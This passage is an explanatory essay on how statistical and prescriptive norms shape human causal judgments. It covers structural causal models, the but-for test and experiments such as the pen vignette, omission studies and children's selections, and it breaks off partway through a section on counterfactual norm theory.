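# Norms and normality in human judgments of causation, counterfactuals, harm and responsibility

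## What is the difference between causal structure and calling something the cause?

When people explain why something happened, they usually name only one or two of its many causes. After a forest fire, they talk about the camper who dropped a cigarette but rarely mention the oxygen in the air, although the forest could not have burned without it. Philosophers use the term actual causation, or token causation, for the relation people report when they say that one particular event caused another, as in "the lightning strike caused the fire". Causal selection is narrower. It means picking one or a few of the many factors an outcome depended on and calling them "the cause".

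Which event people call the cause seems to depend on norms. When an outcome needed two events, people tend to pick the one that broke a rule or was unusual. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, count this among the most robust findings in experimental philosophy, which tests intuitions with surveys and experiments. The finding is awkward for theorists because the structural causal model, the usual formal tool for studying causes, doesn't represent rules or what is usual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the framework built on this model now dominates discussion of causation, both in general and in particular cases.

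### A forest fire in three variables

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock introduce the idea with a forest fire in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). Their model has three variables, each with the value 1 or 0. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns.

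The equation for F has two versions. In the conjunctive version, the wood is so wet that it takes both sources of flame to start a fire, so F = min(L, M), which is 1 only when L and M are both 1. In the disjunctive version, either source is enough, so F = max(L, M).

L and M also need values. The weather determines whether lightning strikes, and the arsonist's state of mind determines whether she drops the match, but a modeler interested in the fire may not care about the details. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore combine these factors into one background variable, U, whose value is a pair (i, j), and add the equations L = i and M = j. Variables like U, which take their values from outside the model, are called exogenous, while L, M and F are endogenous. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, and the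 forest burns in both versions. As long as the model contains no loops, in which two variables each depend on the other, the context and the equations together determine everything that actually happens.

The equals sign in these equations works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Setting L and M to 1 makes F equal to 1, but setting F to 1, say by starting the fire with a flamethrower, doesn't change whether lightning struck or anyone dropped a match. The equation F = max(L, M) means that a match would have been enough on this occasion, with the wood and the air as they were, not that matches always start forest fires. Oxygen is part of the background assumed by the equation and has no variable of its own, so it can't be varied within the model. Whoever builds the model therefore decides some of what can come out as a cause when choosing the variables. Without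 a variable for lightning, no analysis of the model could find that lightning caused the fire.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. To work out its effect, we replace the variable's equation with the chosen value, leave the other equations unchanged and solve again. Anything that overrides the variable's usual causes counts as an intervention, whether or not a person is involved.

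We can use interventions to evaluate counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. To find out whether the forest would have burned without the match, we keep the actual context (1, 1), replace M = j with M = 0, and recompute F. The table shows the results for both versions.

| In the context (1, 1) | Conjunctive: F = min(L, M) | Disjunctive: F = max(L, M) |
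|---|---|---|
| No intervention | F = 1 | F = 1 |
| Set L = 0 | F = 0 | F = 1 |
| Set M = 0 | F = 0 | F = 1 |
| Set L = 0 and M = 0 | F = 0 | F = 0 |

Supposing that a variable had a different value is different from learning that it did. The entry on causal reasoning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a barn where a small fire starts, the sprinklers come on and the barn survives. The question is whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinklers had failed. Someone who looked in and saw dry sprinklers could reasonably infer that there had been no fire, but someone answering the counterfactual question should keep the fire and change only the sprinklers. A structural causal model gives this result because an intervention on the sprinklers leaves the context unchanged, and the entry reports that people reason the same way. That is some reason to take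 these models seriously as an account of how people think, in addition to their use in statistics and computer science.

### The but-for test

The oldest test for a cause uses one such counterfactual. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a cause is an object followed by another, where "if the first object had not been, the second ...". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, made this remark the starting point of the modern counterfactual theory. Lawyers call it the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, notes that in both criminal and private law, a court must usually find but-for causation before it holds anyone liable.

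In a structural causal model the test has an exact form. For Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome in a given context if three things hold:

1. The event and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Some intervention that gives the event's variables other values makes the outcome fail to happen.
3. No smaller part of the event already meets the first two conditions.

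The third condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, the combination of dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match did.

In the context (1, 1), the lightning and the match are each a but-for cause in the conjunctive model, because setting either L or M to 0 prevents the fire. In the disjunctive model, neither passes the but-for test, because either one alone still burns the forest down. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) points out that the pair taken together does pass, because removing both prevents the fire and removing only one does not.

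Many people find the disjunctive verdict hard to accept, and in some cases it is plainly wrong. In an example Halpern and Hitchcock use, an assassin poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands by, ready to poison it if the assassin does not. The victim drinks and dies. Without the assassin's act, the backup's poison would have killed the victim anyway, yet nobody doubts that the assassin killed him. Philosophers call this preemption. Under the best-known repair, the Halpern-Pearl definition, we test whether the outcome depends on the act while holding some other variables fixed, in this case the backup's inaction.

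The conjunctive case matters more for what follows because the counterfactual test has no such trouble there. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares several versions of that definition, and all of them, like the plain but-for test, count both the lightning and the arsonist as causes of the conjunctive fire. If people still favor one of the two, the problem raised by the backup assassin doesn't explain why.

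### What depends on what, and what caused what

By causal structure, Halpern and Hitchcock mean the pattern of dependence in a model, that is, what would happen under each possible intervention. They argue that using a model with causal arrows to define causes isn't circular, because the model contains no statements of the form "this event caused that one". They also hold that once someone has chosen a suitable set of variables, there is a fact about which equations are right. One can in principle check this by intervening, as *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) also stresses. Two people with quite different morals should therefore be able to agree that the wet forest needed both flames to burn.

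Describing causal structure does not by itself identify the actual cause. Hitchcock (2007), in *Three Concepts of Causation*, observes that causal structure does not come in neat packages of the form "C causes E". A set of equations for the assassin, the backup and the death captures every relevant counterfactual, but one cannot read off from them that the assassin's poison caused the death. Getting from the equations to a claim about the cause requires a rule, and the but-for test and the Halpern-Pearl definition are both candidates.

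Selecting the cause requires still more. Suppose a modeler gives oxygen its own variable, O, so that the conjunctive equation becomes F = min(L, M, O). The but-for test now identifies three causes. But most people asked about the fire would leave out the oxygen, and many might mention only the arsonist.

The distinction between "a cause" and "the cause" is hard to maintain in practice. Experimenters often ask people how far they agree that an event "caused" an outcome, which uses neither phrase, and people still select some events over others. Much of the disagreement between philosophers is about whether people are denying that the other events were causes or only passing over them.

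### An old quarrel about selection

John Stuart Mill saw no philosophical justification for singling out one condition as the cause of an event. He wrote in *A System of Logic* that an event normally follows from several conditions together and that the real cause "is the whole of these antecedents", although people commonly call one of them the cause and the others mere conditions. Lewis held a similar view. He allowed that people may select the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about. He had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination", since he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes in the first place. Ned Hall, a later philosopher in this tradition, called this sense of cause "egalitarian", meaning that a complete list of the causes of a fire has to include the oxygen and the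 dry wood.

*Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, starts from the practical difficulty that countless things pass the but-for test for any accident, but a judge deciding whether a later event relieves the defendant of liability cannot treat them all alike. English judges have often said they decide such questions by common sense. In 1942 Lord Wright appealed to causation as "the man in the street" understands it, rather than as the scientist or the metaphysician does. Critics dismiss this as an empty slogan, but Hart and Honoré thought common sense followed principles that could be stated.

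Summers finds two main principles for selecting the cause in Hart and Honoré's book. According to the principle he calls abnormality, a cause is a "departure from the normal, ordinary, or reasonably expected course of events". When a fire breaks out, lightning or a short circuit counts as such a departure, but the presence of oxygen usually doesn't. Normality depends on the setting, though, so oxygen may well be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes special care to keep it out. The other principle gives special status to free, deliberate human action, even when it was foreseeable. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them. The forest would not have burned down without both acts, as in the conjunctive model, but Hart and Honoré call only the second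 man's act the cause.

What counts as normal can also depend on who is asking. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, repeats an example of an Indian famine. A peasant blames the drought, while a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves, since other governments do. In a more fanciful version from philosophers, scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen rare, watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope and attribute it to the oxygen. Bebb and Beebee note that this version is untested because no such subjects exist.

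Lipton did not think the account worked as it stood. Many causes are neither abnormal nor deliberate. When old people die of pneumonia, for example, pneumonia is the cause even though such deaths are common. He also doubted that differences in what people find abnormal could explain the famine case, because the drought and the missing reserves would each explain the famine even if both were the norm. These are good objections to making abnormality a requirement. They are less effective against the weaker claim that, among the factors an outcome needed, people are more likely to select the abnormal ones, which later experimenters took up.

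The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Lewis listed abnormality among the things people select causes by, and Hart and Honoré accepted that a cause must normally be something without which the harm would not have happened. They disagreed about whether selection is part of the concept of causation or something people do with the concept afterwards. There are practical reasons to want an egalitarian concept. A court might need to know what harm a careless act led to before it asks whether the defendant is culpable, and it could hardly do that if what the act caused already depended partly on culpability.

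Bebb and Beebee describe two ways an egalitarian can explain the evidence that people select some causes over others. She can say that the mental process behind these selective judgments is faulty and produces false beliefs about what caused what. Or she can say that the beliefs are correct and that people, as good conversationalists, just don't mention the causes everyone takes for granted. Both replies are reasonable, and showing that people select causes does not refute either.

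### What "normal" covers

Hart and Honoré's idea of the normal course of events combines several things that later writers separate. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, distinguish statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. A day that is unusually cold for the time of year departs from a statistical norm, though no one has done wrong. Interrupting a speaker breaks a prescriptive norm, even in a department where people do it every week. Prescriptive norms may be moral or legal, or they may come from an institution's policy, such as a firm's rule that staff who stay at home must bring a doctor's note.

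Hitchcock and Knobe add norms of proper functioning, which apply to artifacts and to living things and their parts. A car engine that stalls at every traffic light isn't working as it is supposed to, even though stalling isn't morally wrong, and this would be true even if most engines of that make stalled too.

Even whether an event is statistically normal depends on the reference class. Bebb and Beebee describe a woman who eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten, but today has accepted an invitation and is at a café. Her absence from the desk is unusual among all working days, but it is what always happens on days when she has accepted an invitation.

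Hitchcock and Knobe nonetheless propose that people combine these considerations into one overall sense of how normal an event is. They point out that calling a person abnormal is seldom a purely statistical or purely moral remark. They suspect that people use each sort of norm as a rough guide to the other, expecting others to do what is best and assuming that what many people do cannot be very bad. Halpern and Hitchcock say something similar, but warn that such reasoning can go wrong. Less than a century ago, teachers forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people did. Whether there really is a single scale is an empirical question. In the meantime, "normality" is a useful word for how well an event or situation fits statistical and prescriptive norms taken together, with proper functioning usually counted among the prescriptive ones.

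### Where the equations run out

Exchanging L and M in F = min(L, M) changes nothing, and in the context (1, 1) both have the same value. Any definition of a cause that uses only the equations and the context must therefore treat the lightning and the match alike. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has an early version of the example in which both sources of the fire are lit matches, and equal treatment seems right in that case.

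When an outcome depends on two events, calling both of them causes seems less right if one breaks a rule. In the best-known experiment, a shortage of pens depended on both a professor taking one against the rules and an assistant taking one with permission. People agreed that the professor had caused the shortage but disagreed that the assistant had, so they distinguished between events that have the same role in the model's equations. Halpern and Hitchcock propose adding a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are to the model, while keeping the equations as the "objective core" of causation, in the words of *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013). But the difference might instead come from a wish to blame or from how people interpret the question, or a better choice of variables might capture it without a ranking. The question is whether a model of how people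 see the world needs more than equations, and if so, what must be added.

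## How do broken norms change which event people call the cause?

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the pen experiment in 2008. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, even though the receptionist keeps emailing the professors reminders. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

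Each participant rated one of two statements, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement about the professor averaged 5.2 and the one about the assistant 2.8. Since 4 is neutral, participants on average rejected the statement about the assistant, even though nobody had asked them to choose between the two. *Cause and Norm* takes this as a sign that causes compete, so that people are less willing to call the assistant the cause simply because the story includes a better candidate.

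Pen-taking is common in both groups in the story so that the effect of breaking a rule can be separated from the effect of doing something unusual. Most people follow rules most of the time, so an act that breaks a rule is usually also unusual, and the philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that this unusualness might explain an apparently moral effect. In the pen vignette, the professor behaves as professors in that department usually do, and people still pick him as the cause. A broken rule can therefore matter even when breaking it is common, though the result leaves open whether unusualness matters as well.

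### Broken norms with nobody to blame

Participants may simply have been blaming Professor Smith, since he did something mildly wrong and something bad came of it. So Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story in which something violates a norm but nobody is at fault. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, but not if only one does. The black wire belongs on the battery, and the red wire belongs in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery and the machine short-circuits. People tended to agree that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit (4.9 on the same scale) and to disagree that the black wire's did (2.7). The gap is almost as wide as in the pen vignette.

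In a second story, breaking a rule does some good. An intern wants to give a patient with kidney problems a new drug, and needs signatures from the pharmacist and the attending doctor. The drug can have dangerous side effects, and hospital policy forbids using it for kidney problems. The pharmacist checks that there is enough in stock and signs. The doctor knows about the policy and signs anyway. The patient recovers at once and suffers no ill effects. People gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 3.9 as the cause of the recovery, and the pharmacist's 2.5. Breaking the rule raised the doctor's rating, but it was still just below neutral, so on average people did not agree that his decision was the cause.

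The two stories were part of a questionnaire with 3,422 respondents, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. The philosophers showed the same pattern, even though many of them have probably met the argument that all necessary conditions are equally causes. *Cause and Norm* reports the same two averages for the philosophers, 5.3 and 3.5, in both stories. This may be a misprint, so the direction of their answers is more reliable than the exact figures.

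A defender of the egalitarian view could still object that a statement that something "caused" an outcome may invite people to choose a single cause. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, therefore asked about "one of the causes". In their story, Greta drives into an intersection on a green light while Rachel, who isn't paying attention, drives in on a red one. Neither stops, and the cars collide. Among 587 participants, average agreement that the driver's conduct was one of the causes was 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta. A third of the participants had first read that many things were causes of the collision. Another third had read this and also that the collision would not have happened if one of the drivers had acted differently. For those asked about Greta, that driver was Greta. Neither addition had a detectable effect.

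This counts against the idea that people merely leave out causes that everyone takes for granted, because the question named Greta's driving and people still tended to reject it as a cause. But about 38% of those asked agreed, at least slightly, that Greta's conduct was one of the causes. "Greta's driving was one of the causes" may also sound like an accusation, which some people don't want to make even though they know the crash depended on her.

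A smaller experiment by the same group, with 81 participants, gives that suggestion some support. In this version of the story, a physics student says that Rachel is legally to blame, but that "considering the physics of the situation" Greta's driving was also one of the causes. The statement participants rated began with the same phrase. Greta's average was now 4.62, on the agreeing side of neutral, but Rachel's was still more than a point higher, at 5.71. Separating physics from fault seems to move people partway towards the egalitarian answer, though some of them may just have deferred to the student.

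Breaking a norm can affect whom people select as the cause even when the norm has no connection with the effect. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) found this in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, for which 2,022 people read about Alice and Zoe, who both sometimes use their company's central computer. Unknown to anyone, the computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address whenever two people are logged in at once. The researchers varied who logged in first, whether Zoe was breaking a norm and whether the effect was good, bad or neutral. When the two women did the same thing one after the other, people tended to choose the later one as the cause, but this preference almost disappeared if only the earlier one had broken a norm.

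### Is it the forbidden act or the unusual one?

Psychologists had connected causal explanation with unusualness well before the pen vignette. In 1986 Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions focus model, in which people explain an event by picking out the condition that departs from what they expect. Like Hart and Honoré's similar principle of abnormality, the model leaves open whether an act has to be rare or wrong to stand out. To find out, experimenters have to vary an act's rarity or its wrongness while keeping the other fixed.

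One way to isolate prescriptive norms is to have people with different moral views judge the same act. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong did this in 2008 with abortion. *Cause and Norm* reports that pro-life and pro-choice people reached different causal judgments about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. Since both groups judged the same acts, how common such acts are can't easily explain the disagreement. However, the study was about the difference between doing something and allowing it to happen, which is close to the question of what caused what but not quite the same.

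The effect of statistical norms is less clear. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) changed the pen vignette so that taking pens was still typical of professors but was now unusual for assistants. If unusual acts seem more causal, the assistant's rating should have gone up. According to *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose 2012), it did not differ significantly from the rating Knobe and Fraser had found. Roxborough and Cumby then compared the professor's ratings across the two studies, found a difference, and concluded that statistical norms do affect causal judgments, though not as they had predicted. This evidence is weak because they made the comparison only after the predicted effect had failed to appear, the students came from two different countries, and one of the studies had just 18 participants.

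Sytsma and colleagues also noted that "typical" can mean typical for a group or typical for an individual, a distinction earlier researchers had not made. Suppose that 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during breaks in their seminars, but Professor Madeup almost always does. When she smokes during a break, her behavior is atypical for the group but typical for her.

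Sytsma and colleagues expected the two kinds of typicality to have different effects. In their view, people who say that someone caused a bad outcome are mostly saying that she is responsible for it. What the group usually does should make no difference to that judgment, because "everybody was doing it" is a weak excuse. But a habitual jaywalker who causes an accident seems more responsible than someone who jaywalks once, because her habit made an accident more likely sooner or later. People should therefore rate her as more of a cause, whereas a general preference for abnormal causes would lead them to rate her as less of one.

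Both predictions held in versions of the pen vignette. In a study with 151 people, it made no significant difference whether taking pens was typical of professors or of assistants. In another with 183, the researchers removed the rule about who may take pens, in case it had been masking the effect, and still found no significant difference. They then described each man's own habits instead, once with the rule (216 people) and once without it (167 people). Both times, participants were more likely to say that a man had caused the problem if he usually took pens than if he rarely did. Habit could even outweigh the rule. The assistant got a higher rating than the professor when the assistant had permission and took pens all the time, while the professor had no permission and hardly ever took one.

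One problem with these stories is that a man who takes a pen nearly every time he passes the desk may have taken several more between Monday morning and the moment the receptionist needed one. Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove this delay and found the same effect with 198 people. A last study gave each of 760 people one of the 16 possible combinations of individual and group typicality for the two men. People's answers again depended on the man's own habits and not on his group's. This is a good deal of evidence, but it all comes from versions of one story about pens.

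A different story gave the opposite result for habits. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2018) showed people animated clips of a marketplace with two central parking spaces. On Fridays a delivery truck needs one of the spaces, and it can't deliver if both are taken. Tom parks there every day from Monday to Friday. Ben either does the same or parks there only on Friday. No rule forbids either man from parking. The researchers analyzed answers from 453 people, some of whom saw a version in which a sign mentions the truck, so both men know it may come. In that version, when Ben parked only once, people rated him more of a cause of the failed delivery than Tom, by 6.07 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the sign, there was no significant difference.

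So doing something unusual for him raised a man's rating in the car park but lowered it at the receptionist's desk. This may be because a habit of taking pens is itself careless, since it keeps using up a shared supply. Parking from Monday to Thursday does no harm, because the truck comes only on Friday. Kirfel and Lagnado suggest that people are instead responding to what each man could foresee. If Ben knows that Tom's car is always there, he can tell that his own will block the truck. The clips did not indicate whether the men knew each other's habits, so the experiment can't settle this. In a second experiment, with 735 people, the truck came on no fixed day, averaging one visit every nine days or every four weeks. This time, how often each man parked had no detectable effect on the ratings.

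These studies suggest that, for human actions, breaking a rule affects causal judgments more reliably than acting unusually does. Whether an unusual act seems more of a cause depends on what it is unusual for, what the person knows and perhaps whether the habit is a bad one. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right that people have one overall sense of normality, that sense isn't a simple sum of how rare and how wrong something is.

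### Causes of things that have not happened yet

The effect of what is usual is clearer when the possible causes are objects. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) used short videos in which two balls collide and one heads towards a goal. It must get past a paddle and through a forked tube to reach the goal. Each video stops before the ball arrives, and participants complete the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" from a list that includes the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube and some other event. Earlier experiments had almost always asked about outcomes that had already happened.

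In the first experiment, 275 people watched three videos twice each. They read before one viewing that the balls were not supposed to collide, and before the other that the paddle was supposed to do something different from what it did. In all three videos, people were more likely to call an event the cause when it broke the stated norm than when the norm concerned the other event. The size of the effect varied a lot, with odds ratios of about 14 and 9 in two videos but under 3 in the third. A second experiment, with 359 people and a fourth video, gave similar results.

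The effect was weaker in the videos where the paddle moved after the collision, and the researchers suspected that people also favor the most recent event. They made new versions with the order reversed and showed them to 365 people. Both the norm and the order affected which event people chose as the cause, which fits what Reuter and colleagues found with Alice and Zoe.

In the fourth experiment, 211 people learned what was normal from a pattern of events instead of a stated rule. Half first watched five videos in which the balls missed each other and the paddle stayed still. The other half watched five in which the balls collided and the paddle moved to block the tube. Everybody then saw a test video in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. The collision was abnormal for the first group, and the motionless paddle was abnormal for the second. People were again more likely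 to choose the abnormal event as the cause.

Henne and colleagues also varied how much the balls seemed like agents. Some participants saw plain balls and read that the laws of physics fully determined their movements. Others saw balls with faces and read that people were controlling them. The faces made the collision look more intentional but had no detectable effect on which event people chose. This makes it harder to explain the preference for abnormal causes as a reaction to people behaving badly. However, the effect of the norm was no longer significant when the statistical model included participants' ratings of how responsible the ball would be. This would be expected if participants took "responsible" to mean only "the cause", as they may have. Some p-values for the third and fourth experiments don't match their test statistics, but this does not affect the large effects of norms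 in the first two.

### Failing to water the plants

Norms matter more when the candidate causes are omissions. Suppose Mary agrees to water her friend Sam's plant while Sam is away, but she doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would say that Mary's failure to water the plant caused its death. But the plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, so his failure passes the but-for test too, as does everyone else's. The philosopher Peter Menzies called this the problem of profligate causes.

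Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, proposed in 2005 that norms solve this problem. On her account, an omission causes an outcome only if the missing act would have been a normal way of preventing that outcome. Mary was supposed to water the plant, so her omission is a cause, but Bush's is not. This gives norms a larger role than selecting among causes. In the pen vignette, one can say that both acts were causes and that people mention only one of them, but on McGrath's account norms determine whether an omission is a cause at all.

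*Cause and Norm* describes an early experiment by Knobe on an omission. A factory has a rule that Lauren, not Jane, puts oil in the machines. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down, though Jane could have prevented this just as easily. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated Lauren as the cause of the breakdown at 3.34 on average and Jane at 0.37.

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, investigated whether people deny that omissions that break no norm are causes or only give them lower ratings. In one experiment, 58 people read about an invented game in which Zach fails to warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules let Zach speak, so that a teammate would expect a warning, 72% answered yes when asked whether his silence had caused Harmon to get out, compared with 24% when the rules forbade him to speak.

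A second experiment used the story of the machine that needs oil again. Janet is supposed to oil it and doesn't, and neither does Kate. When oiling the machine was no part of Kate's job, 21% of participants said that her omission had caused the breakdown. When she was Janet's backup, 92% did. Nearly everyone named Janet in both versions, so Kate's failure didn't make Janet's seem less of a cause. People are evidently willing to name two causes when both break a norm, and the same was true of actions in a story about two roommates who each take a forbidden dollar from a jar. A preference for naming only one cause therefore can't fully explain why people leave out someone who broke no norm.

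Participants in these surveys may have been guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear, so Henne and colleagues also ran a memory test. People read a longer version of the oil story, which said that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down. Later they had to fill in that verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered it as "caused" or another form of "cause", compared with 48% when she was not. A memory task gives people little reason to express an opinion about Kate, so it is harder to attribute this result to politeness or a misunderstood question.

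The philosopher Helen Beebee argues that omissions explain outcomes without causing them, and that people confuse explanation with causation. In another experiment, Henne and colleagues asked some students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown and others whether the machine broke down because of it. The two groups gave almost identical answers, and students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no more reluctant to call the omission a cause. The researchers take this as evidence against Beebee's view, though they acknowledge that the inference rests on a negative result. People who confused causation with explanation would also give the same answer to both questions.

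Clarke and colleagues compared omissions with actions. In a version of their traffic story read by 197 people, Rachel is described as either turning left on a red light or failing to brake. People agreed almost equally that each was one of the causes of the collision, with average ratings of 6.08 for turning and 5.98 for failing to brake. In another version, read by 144 people, a faulty traffic light shows green to both drivers, so neither is breaking the law. Rachel's driving into the intersection then averaged 4.24 and her not stopping averaged 4.58, which is not a significant difference, while the faulty light averaged 6.13. As with the two wires, people rated a malfunctioning device as more of a cause than human conduct that broke no rule.

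People don't accept every absence as a cause. Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery gave participants a story in which Susan climbs a rope to the rafters in gym class. Most denied that the rope's not breaking caused her to reach the top, with an average rating of 2.73 out of 7. Describing the rope as old and worn raised the average to 3.06, which was not a significant difference. Ropes are meant to hold, so the rope's not breaking violates no norm, and McGrath's account predicts this result. But the rope case also differs from Rachel's failure to brake because no person failed to do anything.

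### Children and broken rules

In 2016, Jana Samland and colleagues gave adults and five-year-olds a version of the pen vignette with animals instead of office staff. Ozdemir and Walker describe it in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* There are ten pens, which bears may take but hedgehogs may not. A bear and a hedgehog take five each, leaving none. Both children and adults tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. Children still tended to say this when the hedgehog did not know about the rule, but adults changed their answers.

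A child might give this answer just by matching something bad with someone naughty, without thinking about what the outcome depended on. Ozdemir and Walker therefore removed the rules and the animals. They showed adults and children aged five to seven a box that plays music when the stars on top spin. One star had spun on all four of its trials and another on only two. In one version, the music played only if both stars spun. Both did, and participants had to say which star's spinning explained the music. When the outcome needed both events, 78% of adults chose the less expected one. Across the whole experiment, which included cases where one event was enough, 31 of the 32 children chose the more expected one.

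The children might have preferred the star that always worked, so a second experiment used one star that worked three times out of four and another that worked once out of four. Thirty of 32 children still chose the more expected event. The adults' preference was weaker this time, at 67%, and was not quite statistically significant.

In the third experiment, fans pushed balls that could knock another ball into a goal, so the children could see how everything worked. When the goal needed both fans, 43% of the children's answers picked the abnormal event, compared with 6% when one fan was enough. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helps children imagine how things could have gone otherwise. That may be right, but 43% is no different from chance, so it doesn't show that children share the adults' preference for abnormal causes. Around half of the children in these experiments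 also answered "both" at first, which is a valid answer, and chose one event only when the experimenter pressed them.

On this evidence, children respond to broken rules before they reliably respond to unusual events. If so, adults may treat the two alike because they extended to unusual events a way of thinking that began with rules. But only two studies address this, and they used very different tasks. In the second, the unusual event often involved a star that looked broken, so a child who said the working star caused the music may just have been reasoning that working objects are the ones that produce effects.

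### Replication

In 2018, twenty teams in eight countries reported the results of repeating 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results held up. According to FORRT's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, part of an online atlas of replications, the project included *Cause and Norm*, and later researchers have cited the project in support of the effect of norms on causal judgment. FORRT's *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think* records that the project also successfully repeated Livengood and Machery's work on absences, with a medium-sized effect. But FORRT's *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control* lists a failed replication of a 2011 study by Mark Alicke, David Rose and Dori Bloom, who hold that a desire to blame drives causal judgments.

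The kind of study seems to have affected whether it replicated. Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* reported that experiments varying a story's content replicated at very high rates, while those looking for differences between people or effects of the setting often failed. A reader objected that the project included very few studies of demographic differences, and that these look for smaller effects, which are harder to replicate. Most of the experiments on norms and causes vary the story, which is reassuring, but the one on abortion compares people with different moral views, so it belongs to the less secure kind.

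*The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* (Kirfel and Phillips, 2022) reports two large experiments that replicate and extend twelve studies from the literature on norm violations, which covers judgments about freedom, intention and happiness as well as causation. The paper also examines how much depends on what the person who breaks the norm knows, the question raised by the examples of the sign in the car park and the ignorant hedgehog.

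The evidence for the basic finding goes beyond exact replications. Different groups of researchers have found it with pens, wires, cars, oil and colliding balls, in ratings, forced choices and memory errors. It is unlikely that all these studies erred in the same direction. The evidence is much stronger for broken rules and malfunctions than for unusual human actions, where the results depend on the story.

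The participants in these experiments are less varied than the stories. Sytsma and colleagues tested only native English speakers, Reuter and colleagues excluded anyone whose mother tongue was not English, and both papers by Henne and colleagues relied on people in the United States. None of these experiments compares cultures. Different societies count different acts as breaking a norm, so their members probably disagree about particular causes. But samples like these can't show whether people in all societies would treat a broken norm in the same way when judging causes.

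## Do norms also change which alternatives people imagine and what they say would have happened?

In the pen experiment, the receptionist would still have had a pen if either Professor Smith or the assistant had not taken one. If people judge causes by thinking about what would have happened otherwise, they need some reason to treat the two actions differently. Perhaps the norm affects which alternatives seem worth considering, so that people imagine the professor leaving the pens alone but don't imagine the assistant doing so. Or perhaps it affects which statements of the form "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened" they accept as true.

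A counterfactual can be true even when the alternative it describes is irrelevant. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe illustrate this in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* with a group of people who give a terrible presentation. The presentation would surely not have happened if the earth had had no gravity, but it would be absurd to say that gravity caused the disaster, because nobody thinks a world without gravity is relevant to what went wrong. The traffic study by Clarke and colleagues also supports the distinction between truth and relevance, since reminding people that the collision depended on Greta did not make them more willing to call her driving a cause.

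### Undoing an accident

Psychologists first studied which alternatives people think of on their own. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky used a story about Mr. Jones, who dies in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he leaves the office at his usual time but takes an unusual route. In another he takes his usual route but leaves early. Participants suggested how his family and friends would finish the thought "if only...". Participants tended to change whatever had been unusual, which was the route in the first version and the time in the second.

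Kahneman and Tversky propose a downhill rule, under which people mentally undo an event by removing something unexpected. They also propose a focus rule, under which people change something about the person or object they are focusing on.

In 1986 Kahneman and Dale Miller developed these ideas into norm theory. According to the summary by Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, an event brings back memories of similar events, which form a norm against which a person judges how normal the event is. People build the norm on the spot, so it varies with the context. Someone at a wedding on board an airplane remembers other weddings, most of which were on the ground. The norm shares some features with the actual event, such as a bride, but differs in others, such as the location. Kahneman and Miller call a feature mutable if people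 can easily imagine it being different. If a guest faints on the airplane, it is easy to imagine a church wedding where she doesn't, but less natural to imagine the same flight without a best man.

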